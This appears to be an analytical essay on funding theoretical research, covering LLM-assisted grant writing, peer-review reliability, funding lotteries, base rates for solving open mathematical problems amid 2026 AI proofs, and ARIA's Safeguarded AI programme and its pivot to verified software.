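Applicants can now get fluent, persuasive text from a language model. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 5,700 confidential NIH and NSF proposals from two American universities, using word frequencies to estimate how much a model had contributed to each abstract. Among NIH proposals by the same researcher, high use of language models (the 75th percentile) was associated with a funding probability about 4 percentage points higher than low use (the 25th percentile). There was no clear difference at NSF.

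Proposals with heavier model use were also less distinctive. Among funded projects, the same increase in use was associated with abstracts 4 or 5 percentile points closer to what the agency had recently funded. When Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021, their distinctiveness hardly changed, so the models' prose style can't fully explain this. NIH projects with heavier use produced about 5% more papers in their first year or two, but no clear increase in highly cited ones. None of this proves that the models caused the differences, because researchers may rely on models more when they propose safer projects.

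Funders can't reliably spot such text by its vocabulary. *LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) studied 221,425 abstracts and found that words typical of language models became 27% more common at NIH after ChatGPT's release, and over 50% more common at NSF and UK Research and Innovation. By 2026 the rate had fallen at NSF and UK Research and Innovation but was still rising at NIH. Applicants to the two agencies where it fell may be using models less, or newer models may use different words.

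Neither study measured whether applicants who use models overstate their impact. But polished prose is now much weaker evidence than it used to be that an applicant put time into a proposal.

### Do better scores mean better results?

NIH panels give each application a percentile score, where lower is better, and NIH mostly funds applications in order of score until the money runs out. In the largest test of these scores, which Clancy reviews in *What does peer review know?*, Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) compared the scores of 137,215 grants from 1980 to 2008 with the resulting papers, citations and patents. A score one standard deviation worse, or about 10 percentile points, was associated with 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents that built on the work.

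Li and Agha controlled for each applicant's publications, earlier grants and institution, so reviewers had noticed something that a CV would not reveal. The reviewers' scores also predicted exceptional work. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22% fewer papers among the most cited 0.1%.

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. The scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. The area under the curve was 0.54, which means that if one grant is randomly chosen from those with above-median citations and one from those below, the more cited grant has the better score 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

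Both findings can be right, because a real average difference can be almost useless for judging individual projects. The grants in Li and Agha's data averaged 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% difference is about 44 citations, or 0.08 standard deviations, and a relationship that weak explains less than 1% of the variation. The difference is easy to detect across 137,215 grants, but a funder comparing two proposals would hardly notice it.

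Clancy attributes the disagreement partly to Fang and colleagues' use of raw citation counts, which a few extremely successful grants can dominate. He prefers logarithms, which reduce their influence. This is a fair objection to the 1% figure, but it doesn't affect the 0.54, which depends only on whether a grant was above or below the median.

Studying only high-scoring proposals also hides some of the reviewers' skill. Suppose scores and later results follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.4 among all applicants. Among the best-scored fifth, the correlation falls to 0.2, and the share of variation that scores explain falls from 16% to 4%. This is because scores differ much less within this group than among all applicants, while luck affects results just as much. Under the same bell-curve assumption, scores that explain 1% of the variation within the top fifth would explain about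 4% among all applicants. The true figure could be higher if panels are especially good at recognising hopeless proposals.

Researchers can seldom check how rejected projects would have performed, because those projects don't get the money. In 2009, however, an economic stimulus gave NIH $1.7 billion for projects it would normally have turned down. Clancy reports that Park, Lee and Kim found that normally funded projects produced 13% more papers than the stimulus projects. The normally funded projects also had a 7% chance of producing one of the most cited 5% of papers, compared with 4% for the stimulus projects. The panels' preferences therefore had some predictive value, although the normally funded group included the best-scored proposals, which are the easiest to recognise.

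Exceptional scores do seem to predict citations. Fang and colleagues found significantly more citations for scores of 2 or better, but little difference between neighbouring scores from 3 to 20. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) summarises other studies in which reviewers could probably separate flawed proposals from good ones but had more trouble ranking the best. In one of them, the best rejected proposals did as well as the accepted ones on measures such as citations.

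### How far reviewers agree

Reviewers can't all predict a project's success if they give it very different scores. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 real applications using NIH's procedure. The researchers found no agreement about quality, and an application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

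But these applications were all good enough for NIH to fund, some immediately and others after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) used data on a full range of applications to show that researchers who analyze only the best ones will often find no agreement between reviewers, even when reviewers agree reasonably well overall. Pier and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that reviewers struggle to tell good applications from excellent ones, but not that their scores are random.

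In a related experiment, described in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), discussion led reviewers on the same panel to agree more, but different panels still didn't agree with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement between reviewers was 0.08 before they met. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels. This is a reason to be wary of the agreement that Sempere's six researchers reached about AI safety grants after talking for an hour.

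Reviewers agree more across a full range of proposals. *Why do reviewers disagree?*, by Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), covers 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders. It measures reliability, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. The reliability of an application's average review score was between 0.50 and 0.65. Consistently harsh or generous reviewers caused little of the disagreement, and reviewers chosen for their expertise disagreed slightly more than others.

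Hesselberg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a single review had a reliability between 0.17 and 0.37. If r is the reliability of one review, the average of k independent reviews has a reliability of

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

| Reliability of one review | Two reviews | Four reviews | Ten reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

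Funders can use these figures as shrinkage factors. Suppose proposals average 4 on a seven-point scale, and one gets a 6 from a single reviewer whose reliability is 0.26. The funder should expect that proposal's average across many more reviewers to be about 4 + 2 × 0.26, or 4.5. If four independent reviewers had given it an average of 6, the estimate would be 5.2. A funder needs at least two independent reviews of each proposal to work out how much of the spread in scores is noise.

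Low reliability leads to the most selection errors when a funder accepts very few proposals. *Assessing quality of selection procedures* (2022) estimates the share of selected proposals that would not have been selected if scores had no noise. This share is about 75% when each proposal gets two low-reliability reviews and 5% are accepted. It is 18% when each gets more than four better reviews and 51% are accepted. Choosing at random would give 95% in the first case and 49% in the second, so even the low-reliability reviews improved selection.

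### Whether panels mark down novelty

Reviewers may mark down unusual ideas, in addition to disagreeing with one another. Boudreau and colleagues (2016) ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned proposals to reviewers, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to those close to their own expertise. Random assignment rules out the explanation that harsh reviewers happened to get the most unusual work. But novel projects may also fail more often, so the lower scores could be partly deserved.

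Other evidence is mixed. Peng and colleagues found no significant relationship between a proposal's novelty and its chance of funding at Novo Nordisk. They measured novelty by unusual combinations of journals in the reference list, which could miss a new idea within a familiar subject. Li and Agha found that projects with better review scores tended to produce more hit papers, which counts against the view that panels reject all potential breakthroughs. But they could only study projects that NIH had funded, so a breakthrough that a panel rejected would not appear in their data.

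Experts don't always mark down work close to their own field, as Christiano's relative optimism about MIRI in 2016 shows.

### Partial lotteries

If reviewers can reject weak proposals but not rank strong ones, a funder could use them only to screen out the weak ones. Fang and colleagues suggest that NIH identify the best 20% of applications and then fund some of them at random or according to its priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council had already introduced a lottery for its Explorer Grants. Pier and her co-authors also recommend a lottery among the stronger proposals, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*.

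These recommendations rest on the weakness of the scores, not on a trial that compared lottery winners with projects a panel had chosen. The NIH data do suggest how much worse a lottery would perform than scores. If NIH could fund only half of the grants that Fang and colleagues studied, choosing by score would include roughly 53% of the more cited half, while a lottery would include 50%. The gap would be larger in a wider pool. Drawing equally from NIH's normal and stimulus projects would have lowered the chance of a highly cited paper from 7% to 5.5%.

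A lottery would also give applicants less reason to exaggerate, because bigger promises would not improve the odds of a proposal that already qualifies. Applicants near the threshold would still have a reason to exaggerate.

The greatest benefit of a lottery may be that the funder can learn what its money achieved by comparing winners with losers, who differ only by chance. FutureSearch's forecaster expected funding Demski to raise the chance of adoption from 22% to 33%. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large, a funder would need about 250 winners and 250 losers. Theoretical AI safety has nowhere near 500 suitable proposals, but a funder could get some evidence by combining several years of lotteries or several kinds of research.

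### AI systems as forecasters

Some researchers have tested whether AI can do better than human reviewers. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) points out that reviewers' scores often correlate with one another at only 0.2 to 0.4, which limits how closely any model can match them. If the correlation is 0.3, even a perfect measure of what reviewers have in common would correlate with a single reviewer's scores at only 0.55. A model may therefore judge proposals well even if its scores differ from the reviewers', and a close match may only reflect imitation.

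Predicting results is a better test. Luo and colleagues (2024) gave language models and neuroscientists pairs of abstracts, one with the real findings and one with altered findings. The models picked the real one 81% of the time and the neuroscientists 63%. Wen and colleagues (2025) tested predictions of which of two AI research ideas would do better on standard benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, a specially trained model was right 64% of the time and experts 49%, no better than guessing.

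Models have improved a lot since then, so these figures probably understate their current abilities. However, both tests involved choosing between two options with a known answer, and Wen and colleagues trained their system on thousands of earlier comparisons. Nobody has thousands of examples of safety theories that did or did not reduce existential risk. An AI forecaster could more plausibly help estimate whether a team will prove a named result, or whether a proof depends on an assumption that real systems violate.

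### What carries over to theoretical safety research

Funders have good reason to suspect that impact claims are inflated, but the studies of exaggeration don't show how much to discount them. The studies measured promotional words, signs of language model use and what academics admitted in interviews. None compared a stated chance of success with how often such projects succeeded.

The findings about reviewers are easier to apply. A safety funder can use reviews to remove proposals with serious flaws, collect several scores for each proposal before any discussion, and treat small score differences among the best proposals as noise. It should expect its reviewers to be less accurate than NIH panels, which assess familiar kinds of projects and see many results within a few years.

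Citations are also a weaker measure of success in safety theory, because other theorists can cite a paper even if its assumptions never fit a real AI system. Suppose reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.2 with citations, and citations have a correlation of 0.3 with a paper's effect on risk. The 0.3 is invented, because nobody has measured it. If scores predict the effect on risk only through citations, their correlation with that effect is 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06.

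The field's small size would make a difference as large as the one between NIH's 7% and 4% hard to detect, because a funder would need about 900 grants in each group to have an 80% chance of finding it. Qualified reviewers are also scarce, and many have worked together or share a view of how AI will develop, so averaging more of their scores would not remove the mistakes they have in common. Reviewers from outside the field can check proofs and could expose some shared assumptions, but they may know too little about AI to judge whether a theorem matters.

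NIH can eventually find out whether a treatment based on its research saves lives, but theoretical safety research has no comparable record of final outcomes. The clearest result a funder can use to score its reviewers' predictions is whether a team solves the mathematical problem it set out to solve.

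## Open problems in mathematics as a reference class

Proposals for theoretical safety research often name a problem and imply that a team can solve it within a few years. Mathematicians have kept lists of unsolved problems for more than a century, and the dates of the solutions give a base rate for that claim. The rate was low until 2026, but AI systems have since raised it so much that forecasts based on the older figures are no longer usable.

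### The outside view

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people underestimate the cost, time and risk of their own plans and overestimate the benefits. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) quotes their explanation that planners neglect information about how similar projects turned out. Using that information is called the outside view. Multiplying the five factors of an impact claim means taking an inside view, because every factor comes from thinking about the project itself.

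*Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) retells how Kahneman learned the difference between estimating from one's own plan and estimating from similar projects. He was on a team writing a school curriculum, and its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this when he made his own optimistic estimate. The team took eight years to finish.

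Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting. A planner picks a group of similar past projects, finds the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes the first practical use, in transport. In 2005 the American Planning Association advised planners never to rely on conventional forecasts alone.

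The method suits transport because planners can look up what many earlier roads and railways cost. For a theory problem, the equivalent figure is the share of similar problems that people solved within, say, five years.

### How long conjectures used to stay open

In 2014 the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was proposed and, if applicable, resolved. It updated the list in 2020. Bergal reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the data closely. The method also uses unsolved conjectures, counting each as having lasted at least until the present. A half-life of 117 years means that mathematicians resolve about 0.6% of open conjectures each year, or 3% in five years.

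Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, could not reject the hypothesis that the conjectures in their data were proved at a constant rate of 1% a year. They warned that the data were too sparse for a firm conclusion, and that growth in the number of mathematicians probably hid the true distribution. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tracks several well-known lists of open problems, which give similar rates excluding solutions found with AI.

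| Problems | Solved without AI | Rate per problem per year | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjectures on Wikipedia | Half-life of 117 years | 0.6% | 3% |
| Millennium Prize Problems, 2000–2025 | 1 of 7 | 0.6% | 3% |
| Smale's problems, 1998–2025 | 4 of 18 | 0.8% | 4% |
| Green's 100 open problems, 2019–2025 | 13 of 101 | 1.8% | 9% |

These samples are biased in both directions. Bergal notes that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which makes the rate look too high. But a problem may also become famous because it is unusually hard, which makes the rate look too low. The rates also include years when hardly anyone was working on the problem, so a funded team working full time should have a better chance than the table suggests.

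Less famous problems can be solved at much higher rates. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists hundreds of problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 problems on the site changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. The site still listed 652 open problems a year later, so the rate was very roughly 10% a year. Some of the 111 had been solved years earlier but were still listed as open, so part of this apparent progress was better record-keeping.

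### Thirty-two problems in six months

In August 2026, *How much has discovery accelerated?* found three problems from the established lists that people had solved with AI that year. It called this weak evidence of acceleration, but stronger evidence appeared within two months.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, all from an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. The 372 include 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rank as most important. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026), so the model fully solved about 6% of them. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved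 the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four.

At most 31 problems were solved in those 34 years, or about 0.9 a year. Roughly 100 problems were open at a time, so each had slightly less than a 1% chance of being solved in any given year, in line with the table. The recent pace is 64 a year, about 70 times faster.

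djbinder found that counterexamples, which can be easy to check once discovered, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The low share matters for safety theory, which usually needs a proof that something holds in every case.

### Forecasts based on the old rate

If a famous problem has a 0.9% chance of being solved each year, it has a 4% chance of being solved within five years. If a third of the remaining problems were solved every six months, the five-year chance would be 98%. The first figure is obsolete, but the second is also hard to believe, because the problems AI has not yet solved are probably harder than the ones it has.

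*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) provides the best evidence of how much open problems vary in difficulty. Bloom chose 68 open conjectures in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty, before any model tried them, so the results include the failures that announcements tend to leave out. Each of five models made one attempt per conjecture with a budget of $300. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none.

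Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, often with a larger budget. It solved one conjecture in all six attempts, another in all four, and three more at least once. It made 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures and solved none. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the 14 successes would have been spread over about 13 conjectures instead of five.

A new model therefore seems to solve most of the problems within its ability fairly quickly, and further attempts achieve much less. Future solutions then depend mainly on how much better the next models are. If each year's models solve a tenth of the remaining problems, a given problem has a 41% chance of being solved within five years. If they solve a third of the remaining problems each year, the chance is 87%. A funder can't tell from old records of conjectures which rate is closer to the truth, so forecasts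 about theorems now depend largely on forecasts of AI progress.

The three success rates, 32%, 6% and 3%, also measure different things. The 32% covers everything that people and AI systems solved in six months, the 6% is for one unreleased model on a very large set of problems, and the 3% is for a single cheap attempt by an earlier model. A funder who wants to know whether anyone will prove a conjecture by a certain date should use a rate like the first. The other two are more relevant to deciding whether to pay for one attempt.

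### Problems without a precise statement

Every conjecture in *FrontierMath Erdős* is stated in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The problem lists contain few questions as vague as those in safety theory, where researchers often don't yet know exactly what they want to prove.

Even Erdős's problems took work to state precisely. When a problem was ambiguous, Bloom had to decide which version was most sensible, and when it contained several possible questions, he chose the one that best fitted the spirit of the original. Safety researchers face a harder version of this task. ARC's matching sampling principle is close to an ordinary conjecture, but in its 2022 question about heuristic arguments, ARC asked for a definition of good informal reasoning. Someone had to propose that definition before an AI could start proving a theorem about it.

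Suppose researchers have a 30% chance of finding a precise statement within five years, and that the statement has a 50% chance of capturing what matters for safety. If a proof then has a 5% chance, the chance of a useful theorem is 0.75%. If AI raised the chance of a proof to 60%, the chance of a useful theorem would rise to 9%. Even a guaranteed proof would raise it to just 15%, because AI would have improved only the last of the three steps.

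### Three classes for one agenda

A forecaster also has to decide which past cases a project resembles. ARC's agenda includes a general mathematical conjecture, so one could compare it with famous open problems. ARC is also a small group pursuing a few linked goals that change as it learns, like many young research programmes. A theory of why neural networks behave as they do would almost be a new field.

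No good list of young safety programmes exists, but five documented goals from ARC and MIRI could serve as a very small sample. MIRI did not achieve three of them (a naturalized AIXI, its machine learning agenda and its engineering-heavy research), and ARC set aside a fourth, the general problem of heuristic arguments. The fifth, which led to logical induction, succeeded. One success in five is 20%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 70%.

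Attempts to found a field are even harder to count. People remember thermodynamics because it succeeded, but few historians have listed the attempts that failed, so the 2% in the next table is a guess.

One way to combine the classes is to weight each by how well it seems to fit the project, then average their rates. The 60% in the last column falls between the figures for the two AI progress scenarios above.

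| Reference class | Weight | Five-year chance, old rates | Five-year chance with AI proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous conjectures | 30% | 5% | 60% |
| Young research programmes | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Attempts to found a field | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Weighted average | | 12% | 28% |

AI would probably raise the second and third rates too, but nobody has data on how much. The result also depends on the weights. A reviewer who gave young programmes a weight of 20% and new fields 50% would get 6.5% from the old rates instead of 12%. ARC's estimate of about 10% is between these figures, so the outside view doesn't show that it is inflated.

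The last step is to adjust for what is particular to the project. Suppose a team has proved an early result that half of successful programmes, but only a quarter of unsuccessful ones, would have proved by this point. This doubles the odds of success from 12:88 to 24:88, raising the chance from 12% to 21%. If the reference class already consists of programmes with an early proof, raising the estimate again would count the same fact twice.

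### From proof to use

A theorem reduces risk only if someone uses it, so an impact claim needs a second base rate for how often and how soon people apply theory. Two American studies from the 1960s reached nearly opposite conclusions about this.

The Defense Department's Project Hindsight traced about 700 research advances that had contributed to 20 weapons systems. Only 0.3% came from basic science without a practical aim. The National Science Foundation then paid for a study called TRACES, which followed the origins of five innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder. It classified about 70% of the key events as research done without the eventual application in mind. This research was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

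The studies disagreed partly because Hindsight looked back about 20 years and TRACES about 50. Hindsight's shorter window excluded most of the basic research that TRACES counted. Both also started from successful technologies, so they show how much those technologies depended on theory, but not what share of theories ever become useful, which is what a funder needs to know.

In 2017 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones traced citations between 32 million papers and 4.8 million US patents. About 80% of papers with at least one citation connected to a later patent through a chain of citations, usually two to four links long. Mathematics was among the fields furthest from patents. These figures overstate theory's contribution to inventions, since an inventor may cite a paper that cites a theorem without needing the theorem.

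Delays of this length are a serious problem for safety theory. If half of the theories that eventually become useful do so within 20 years, and the rate is constant, only 16% of them will be useful after five years and 3% after one. Safety theorists can expect to do better, because they choose their problems with an application in mind. But Christiano gives a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, which would leave very little time even for a fast application.

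The AI results of 2026 are too recent to add much to this record. Leech and colleagues list the practical value of one of the most important of them as "none". In that result, an AI model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros in part of the region where mathematicians had not been able to rule them out. The proof guarantees that some algorithms work without random choices, but the versions that use random choices are already fast.

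Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, also knew of no direct practical implications of the October results. One result is a method for computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, in fewer than n log n steps, the best known since the 1960s. The new method replaces log n with log n raised to a power of about 0.9999999999999. Even for a signal with as many values as there are atoms in the observable universe, that would save less than a trillionth of the steps.

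Aaronson has no doubt that if mathematicians came to understand the ideas in all 372 papers, they would find new uses for them, including practical ones. The long delays in TRACES support his view, since few important theories would have looked useful within a week of their proof.

### The weaker link

For a precisely stated problem, whether a solution would apply to real AI now looks more doubtful than whether one will be found. The invented project with five factors had a 5% chance of a solution and a 25% chance that the solution applied to real AI. Suppose AI raises the chance of a solution to 60%. Raising it further to 100% would increase the project's impact by only two thirds, while raising the chance that the solution applies from 25% to 75% would triple it.

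The counterfactual share, meaning the part of the impact that would not have happened anyway, also falls when other people can easily get the same proof. With a counterfactual share of 40%, the project's impact was 0.04%. A 60% chance of a solution would raise that to 0.48%, but only to 0.12% if the counterfactual share drops to 10%. The world becomes much more likely to have the theorem, but a particular team can take credit for only a small part of that increase.

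AI might also make it faster to apply theorems. A model that can prove a theorem in hours may also be able to write the code and run the experiments needed to try it on a real system. This would shorten engineering delays but would not remove the safety tax or show that a theorem's assumptions hold for much more capable systems.

For agendas without a precise statement, there is nothing yet for AI to prove, and the theory may still be the weaker link.

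### What a human theorist adds

According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result in the October release took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation. Leech and colleagues put the cost of that computation very roughly at $100 to $1,000. The model fully solved about one problem in 17, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each full solution cost $1,700 to $17,000. Adamczewski and Bloom arrive at a similar figure of about $10,000 for each conjecture solved in their main test.

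An invented example shows how this changes the case for funding a person. A theorist asks for $300,000 to spend two years on a precisely stated conjecture and has a 20% chance of proving it. Suppose an AI attempt costing $1,000 would succeed on 70% of the conjectures this theorist could prove and on 10% of the others. The AI then has a 22% chance of success. If it fails, the theorist's chance falls to about 8%, because the conjecture is less likely to be an easy one.

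| | Cost | Chance of a proof | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorist, before AI could help | $300,000 | 20% | $1.5 million |
| AI attempt | $1,000 | 22% | $4,500 |
| Theorist, after the AI has failed | $300,000 | 8% | $3.9 million |

Given these figures, a funder should try the AI first and should rarely pay a theorist only to prove a stated conjecture. A theorist who uses AI may do much better than the last row suggests. But a proposal that promises a proof should now report what a strong model did with the problem, along with what earlier mathematicians tried.

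People can also contribute by understanding the proofs. In October Aaronson wrote that humans had understood almost none of them. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. The model's proof passed a computer check, but she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. This lack of understanding is mainly a loss to mathematicians when the theorem is about primes, but it is more serious for a safety theorem, because someone still has to judge whether its assumptions fit real AI.

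### Posing the right problem

Many mathematicians would say that proof was never the hardest part of their work. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Daniel Litt, who finds that "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them". MIRI gives a similar account of how it found logical induction. If most of the difficulty in safety theory also lies in deciding what to prove, making proofs easy to produce removes only a small part of it, and human theorists are still worth funding to choose definitions and questions.

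This reply is persuasive for now, but it may not last. According to Moshkovitz, the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture depends on a completely new and bizarre code, so the model can already invent concepts when a fixed goal requires them. The proof worked, which showed that the concept was a good one. A safety theorist, human or AI, who proposes a definition of honesty or of an explanation has no such test. This is a better reason to expect slow progress than any special human talent for asking questions.

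Faster proofs could still speed up the search for good questions. A theorist used to spend years on a conjecture before learning that it was false, or true but irrelevant. With AI, a theorist might try ten definitions in a year, find out what follows from each, and discard those with absurd consequences. A definition that survives may still describe real AI badly, but the theorist will have spent weeks on each failure instead of years.

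## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and funding in stages

A funder that can't tell which theoretical projects will succeed can pay for them in stages. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, planned much of its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme this way. The programme originally aimed to develop mathematical safety guarantees for advanced AI. Between late 2025 and May 2026, ARIA cancelled an £18 million award, dropped a second round of applications, and refocused the programme on software verification and cybersecurity.

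### Proof instead of sampling

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted more assurance than tests can provide. Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) explains that an evaluator can try only a limited set of questions on a model, and finding no problems gives very little confidence about how the model will handle questions users think of later. ARC sees a similar problem with sampling and hopes to solve it by explaining the network itself. Dalrymple proposed checking what the most powerful AI produces without explaining the AI itself.

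Dalrymple and Skalse (2024) define this approach by three components, which are a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. For a system that balances an electricity grid, engineers, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the grid that includes their uncertainty about it. They also specify what counts as safe, for example by limiting the chance that the system injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. A powerful AI designs the controller and searches for a proof that the controller stays within the limit from every plausible starting point. Finding the proof may be very hard, but checking it is much easier, so a simple program does the checking and nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof.

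Dalrymple called the arrangement a "gatekeeper". Its guarantee is only as good as the model of the grid, so a proof doesn't protect against a kind of failure that the engineers left out of that model.

He divided the programme into three technical areas, each meant to overcome one objection.

| Technical area | Objection | Planned demonstration | What ARIA did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | A tool that lets non-mathematicians model systems such as power grids | Expanded it and renamed it "Tooling" |
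| Machine learning | AI that provably meets a specification can't compete economically | A simulated controller with proven safety bounds that outperforms uncertified ones | Cancelled it |
| Applications | Nobody would use such systems | An organisation running one in practice | Refocused it on cybersecurity |

The objections roughly match the first three factors of an impact claim: solving the theory problem, applying the solution to real AI, and getting people to adopt it. Dalrymple thought that success in any one area would be valuable but that a path to safe transformative AI required all three.

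### A bargain between rivals

The proofs were supposed to reduce the largest risks by making an agreement between competitors seem possible. If scientists came to believe that AI with guarantees was practical, rival developers might agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with such guarantees until the world had adequate defences.

Dalrymple described this as a game between two players. Safe designs provide a share a of the value of unrestricted AI for T years, and all of it afterwards. He discounts later returns at 5.33% a year, so the share of total value that the players keep is

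share kept = a × (1 − 1.0533⁻ᵀ) + 1.0533⁻ᵀ

| Beliefs about safe designs | Years of restriction | Value in the meantime | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | 30 | 3% | 23% |
| After a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 54% |
| Dalrymple's view of the reality after success | 10 | 17% | 66% |

In his model, cooperation becomes rational when the share kept reaches about half. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the shorter wait. If people still expected 30 years of restriction, doubling the value in the meantime from 3% to 6% would raise the share kept to only 26%.

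The plan was therefore vulnerable to fast AI progress. Even in the most optimistic row, rivals must hold back for ten years, and Christiano thinks superintelligence could arrive within one year. The result also depends on how dangerous the players think ordinary AI is. Dalrymple argued that someone with minimal confidence either way should put the chance of an accident at 50%. If the chance is low enough, each player does better by breaking the agreement.

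### One million pounds before eighteen

ARIA first funded mathematicians to design the languages for models, specifications and proofs. Dalrymple had planned to open the applications area last, but moved it up to second after feedback that the work might not be applicable. ARIA gave teams small early grants in that area to find out what users needed. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains.

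According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, the agency expected to pay three to six teams a total of £14.2 million to build software from the theory over 27 to 30 months, and to decide after the first 12 months whether to continue.

ARIA planned to fund machine learning work through a small first phase followed by a single large award. *Safeguarded AI* (2025), its April 2025 call for proposals, offered a total of £1 million to up to five teams of one or two people. Each team would spend three and a half months writing a full proposal for the £18 million award. ARIA said the two phases would help "derisk" the larger award, and warned that it might fund nobody.

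The June call, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (2025), set out what a full proposal had to contain. ARIA allowed up to 10 pages for technical questions and up to 40 for questions about the organisation, including its governance and security. Applicants also needed conditional promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. They had to propose measures of progress, report how well off-the-shelf tools already scored on them, and forecast how both their own work and general AI progress would change those scores. That forecast would have helped ARIA judge counterfactual impact, because the award would make little difference if ordinary models were about to do as well.

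### Stopping at the deadline

Applications were due on 1 October 2025. Close to the deadline, Dalrymple told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not choose none of the applicants. He gave his reasons in an interview published on 28 November, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Leading models had improved faster than he expected over the previous year, which was consistent with measurements by the evaluator METR. He now thought many of the capabilities that the £18 million was meant to develop would soon arrive without it. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and its chief executive agreed.

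ARIA then cancelled the planned second phase of applications in areas such as energy and transport, which was meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. Its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that AI progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI can help or harm people. If anyone can obtain a dangerous model, a gatekeeper restrains only people who choose to use it, and attackers have no reason to do so.

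That reasoning is sound, but "falsified" suggests the hypothesis was more precise than it was, because a claim that something "might not" happen is hard to score without a date or threshold. The hypothesis also wasn't among the open questions Dalrymple listed in 2024, which concerned scheduling, coordination and whether Britain could attract strong enough teams.

### Verified software and red teams

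Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, succeeded Dalrymple as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann explains that ARIA moved the £18 million to the verification tools. Her second reason for the new direction is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI.

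The tools should let many AI agents write software and prove it correct. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now send data over the internet that once travelled through dedicated wires, and AI is making more people capable of attacking them. The US defence research agency DARPA set a precedent with its HACMS programme, whose formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Proofs for larger systems have required too much work, and ARIA hopes AI can do most of it.

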